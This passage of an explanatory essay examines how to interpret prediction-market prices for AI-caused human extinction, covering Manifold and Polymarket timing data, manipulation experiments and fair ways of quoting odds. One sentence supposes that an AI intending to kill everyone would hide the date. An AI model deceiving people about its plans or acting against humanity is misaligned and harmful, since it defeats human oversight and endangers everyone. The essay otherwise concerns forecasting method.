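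The last calculation converts the prices for different dates into yearly risks. It uses 12% for 2060 and 13% for 2150, which gives the largest increase between those dates that the reported prices allow.

| Period | Price at the end of it | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2029 | 5% | about 1% a year |
| 2030 to 2059 | 12% | 0.26% a year |
| 2060 to 2149 | 13% | 0.01% a year |

So the risk per year falls by a factor of four in 2030 and by a factor of twenty in 2060. Someone who expects a single critical period for AI that ends by mid-century could believe this.

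A trader can produce the last figure with very little money, though. In a pool that opened at 13% with 100 shares of each kind, a bet of about 1 mana (about one cent) on YES raises the price to 14%. The same rise in the 2150 contract would double the implied yearly risk after 2060.

There are better reasons to think that most traders never adjusted the prices of later contracts to fit the earlier ones. People who see one deadline at a time barely consider how far away it is, as the forecasts about the Assad regime showed. By the band calculation, a trader who noticed the mismatch could not have profited from correcting it.

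A reader could test this by watching how prices change after important news. If traders share one view of the future, a change in the risk before 2030 should also change the prices for later dates. For example, if Randall's contract rose from 5% to 13% and the yearly risks after 2030 stayed the same, the price for 2060 should rise from 12% to about 19%. If the later prices don't change, either traders think extinction would come sooner but is no more likely by those dates, or nobody has revisited those contracts. The comments and the trading history would often show which.

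Until someone runs that test, it is safest to treat the four later prices as one opinion recorded four times. A reader then has two pieces of information: a 5% price for extinction before 2030 and a 12% or 13% price for extinction at some point. The rate of 0.01% a year comes from the arithmetic and shouldn't be quoted as anyone's forecast.

A reader can also compare these prices with forecasts made without stakes. Manifold's price for 2100, 13%, was about four times the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament and more than thirty times the superforecasters'. It was also far above the 2% on lbiii's Metaculus question about a fall below 5,000 people. These groups differed from Manifold's users in both membership and incentives, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the market. But it is too large for 13% to be presented as the consensus of forecasters.

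### Whether and when on Polymarket

The prices on the extinction ladder seem to reflect traders' opinions about whether extinction will happen more than their opinions about when. The same is true on Polymarket, where conditions are much better. *Whether Is Not When*, the October 2026 paper by Fan and colleagues, measures the two kinds of information separately.

They grouped 1,551 contracts on geopolitical events into 338 ladders. For each day, they kept the contracts traded in the previous three days and used isotonic regression to fit one curve to each ladder's prices. On at least one day, 282 of the ladders had recently traded contracts for two or more deadlines, which gave 12,573 ladder-days (one ladder on one day). The prices needed little correction, since inversions of more than two points appeared on only 0.6% of ladder-days.

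They then split each curve F into two parts:

F(d) = π × G(d)

Here π is the price for the latest deadline, read as the chance that the event happens by then, and G(d) is the chance that it happens by date d if it happens by the latest deadline. A week before the strike, the prices in the Iran ladder were 20% for February 28 and 75% for the end of the year. Dividing the first by the second gives a 27% chance that a strike would come by February 28 if it came by the end of the year.

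The researchers scored each forecast by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the score splits exactly. If we use only the deadlines quoted earlier, the strike on February 28 gives

log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27, or −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9

The first term scores the forecast of whether the event happens, and the second scores the forecast of when. Measuring how much the prices add requires a baseline for each. The baseline for whether was how often events on similar ladders had happened. The baseline for when used the same π, spread over the remaining days at a constant daily chance. In the Iran example, that baseline would have given the first week only 3%, so the market's timing forecast was much better that day.

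For each ladder (a set of prices for different dates), the prices provided an average of 0.25 bits of information per day about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when, so only about one eighth of the information concerned timing. A gain of one bit doubles the probability given to what actually happened, so 0.25 bits raises it by about 19% on (geometric) average and 0.04 bits by about 3%. These estimates are uncertain because the 338 ladders concern only 45 separate conflicts, and the true gain on timing could be zero.

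Nearly all of the timing information came from days when π was at least 50%. When π was below 20%, prices predicted the date less accurately than the constant daily chance did. The extinction ladder would fall in this range, with a π of about 13%. Its G curve puts 38% of the risk before 2030 and 92% before 2060, and the Polymarket results give no reason to trust either figure.

Even a day before an event, market prices gave inaccurate dates. Fan and colleagues took the first deadline priced at 50% or more as the market's predicted date. Of the 50 events they could check, 42 had such a deadline, and it fell a median of 18 days after the event. Traders nonetheless won and lost more money on timing ($836 million) than on whether events would happen ($662 million). A few large accounts seemed to have skill at timing, but adding their recent trades to current prices didn't improve predictions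 of events.

The whole ladder is still more useful than a single contract for judging danger in the near future. When Fan and colleagues treated any chance of at least 50% within seven days as a warning, 44.5% of the warnings from whole ladders were right, compared with 24.1% of those from single contracts. The single contract often had a later deadline, so its price included risk from after that week. Reading Randall's 5% as the danger in the coming year is the same mistake, since that year's share, based on the ladder, is about 1%.

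Polymarket's ladders are close to a best case for this kind of reading. Winners can collect their money, usually within weeks or months, and a typical contract has thousands of trades, so traders have a reason to correct inconsistent prices. The events also happen often enough for researchers to score the forecasts. If even these prices contain so little information about dates, a Manifold ladder that runs to 2150 probably contains less.

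Some of the difficulty may come from the subject, because governments try to hide the date of an attack. A day in advance, Polymarket's traders correctly predicted 51 out of 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were public, compared with 56% of the 193 geopolitical events that had a contract trading by then. Much AI progress is public, but an AI that meant to kill everyone would presumably hide the date too.

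### A forecast that nobody can score

Manifold's prices have a good record overall. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that contracts priced near 40% had resolved YES about 40% of the time. That record doesn't establish that a 5% price on extinction means a 5% chance of extinction.

The track record of prediction markets comes from contracts that could resolve either way with people alive to see the result. Nobody will observe a YES resolution on human extinction, so every extinction contract on record will have resolved NO. A forecaster who always said 0% would have a perfect score on these contracts for as long as anyone was alive to check it, whatever the actual risk.

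A NO is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of extinction before 2030 is 5% or 0.5%. The chance of survival is 95% in the first case and 99.5% in the second. If humanity survives to 2030, they should raise their probability for the lower figure from 50% to only about 51%.

More contracts add little evidence, because they all depend on the same history. If humanity is alive in 2100, the contracts for 2030, 2060, 2080 and 2100 will all have resolved NO, but together they will reflect only one case of survival. It would take about 120 years without extinction for the evidence to favour a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by three to one.

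Asterisk reports that a Kalshi contract on whether weekly COVID cases in Germany would exceed 35,000 traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved YES. This miss alone proves little, since events with a 3% chance do happen. But a researcher can collect hundreds of contracts that traded at 3% and count how many resolved YES, which will never be possible for extinction.

### Do changes tell more than levels?

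Some people accept that the level of an extinction price is unreliable but think its changes are informative. If the traders are unusually worried, or the wait for a payout keeps sceptics out, the price may be too high by about the same amount every day. A fall from 13% to 9% after governments sign a treaty would then be good evidence that the treaty helps.

Rasooly and Rozzi ran an experiment on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024 in which they picked 817 contracts and randomly raised each price by five points, lowered it by five points, or left it alone. The changes weren't based on any news or opinion, so if other traders know what a price should be, they should soon undo them.

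| Time after the bets | Gap between contracts pushed up and pushed down |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the gap remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a five-point change was small enough to leave the prices looking plausible. In their model, traders who treat the current price as evidence reverse only part of a meaningless change, and traders who rely on it entirely don't reverse it at all.

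Contracts with more traders recovered faster. After a week, contracts with more than the median number of traders had undone 33% of the change, compared with 17% for those with fewer. Contracts whose question also appeared on Metaculus had undone 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, perhaps because traders had another number to check against. Both differences are only borderline distinguishable from chance. If the Metaculus difference is real, a Manifold price that agrees with Metaculus may not be independent evidence for the same forecast.

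The experiment left out contracts that would resolve after 2025 and any that would have cost more than 200 mana, then worth $2, to move by five points. Rasooly and Rozzi note that very long contracts, such as those for 2030, may be easier to manipulate. So a five-point change can be cheap and lasting, and in a little-traded extinction contract it isn't good evidence of news.

The bias doesn't stay constant either. As a deadline approaches, traders have less time to wait for a payout, so more sceptics have reason to buy NO. The site's rules change too. In April 2024 Manifold announced that mana donated to charity would soon be worth a tenth as much, and donations to the most popular fund rose more than a hundredfold in the following week. Prices might have moved that week because users wanted to take their mana out of the markets.

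If a year passes without extinction and nothing else changes, the price of Randall's contract should also fall from 5% to about 4%. A price that stays at 5% would mean traders had become more worried or weren't paying attention.

Price changes are more informative when several well-traded contracts move together, soon after an event that could explain the move, and stay at their new level for weeks. Comparing the changes across dates can then show something that no single price could. A treaty that only delays dangerous AI should lower the price for 2030 much more than the price for 2100, while one that makes AI permanently safer should lower both. On Manifold, though, an unchanged price for 2100 might just mean that nobody had traded it.

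A change in a contract's price is more trustworthy than the price itself if the contract is heavily traded and its winners can collect. This is only weakly true of the main extinction contracts, and it is not true of contracts with a dozen traders.

### What a forecaster may fairly quote

News reports often leave out the details readers need for these checks. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found 1,582 sentences quoting market odds in English-language articles from 2024 and 2025, but could link only 918 to a specific contract. They also point out that the odds quoted in an article stay the same after the market price changes.

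Ibrahim and Zaki found that journalists cited a price about 33% more often in the days after it moved by at least five points with a burst of one-sided trading. News could have caused both the trading and the citations, so this isn't evidence of manipulation. They estimate that moving a Polymarket price by five points and getting the move cited would cost between $0.7 million and $1 million, because the contracts that journalists quote are expensive to move. Writers who quote an obscure Manifold contract lose that protection against manipulation.

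Here is a sentence that a forecaster should not write:

> Prediction markets put the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2030 at 13%.

It gives no date, suggests that several markets agree, and leaves out the 5% price for the same event. It also takes its number from the contract that will never settle on whether humanity survived. A fair version has to be longer:

In early 2025, users of the play-money site Manifold priced AI extinction before 2030 at 5% in one contract and 13% in another. The creator of the second contract planned to cancel it in 2027. Nobody could expect to collect winnings from either contract if extinction happened, so the prices are closer to a poll of the site's users than to a measurement of the risk.

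A writer with little space could say that Manifold's users priced the risk at 5% to 13% and call it an informal poll. The writer could likewise summarize the later prices as a single range, 12% to 13% for extinction by any given date from 2060 to 2150. Those later prices don't show which decades are the most dangerous.
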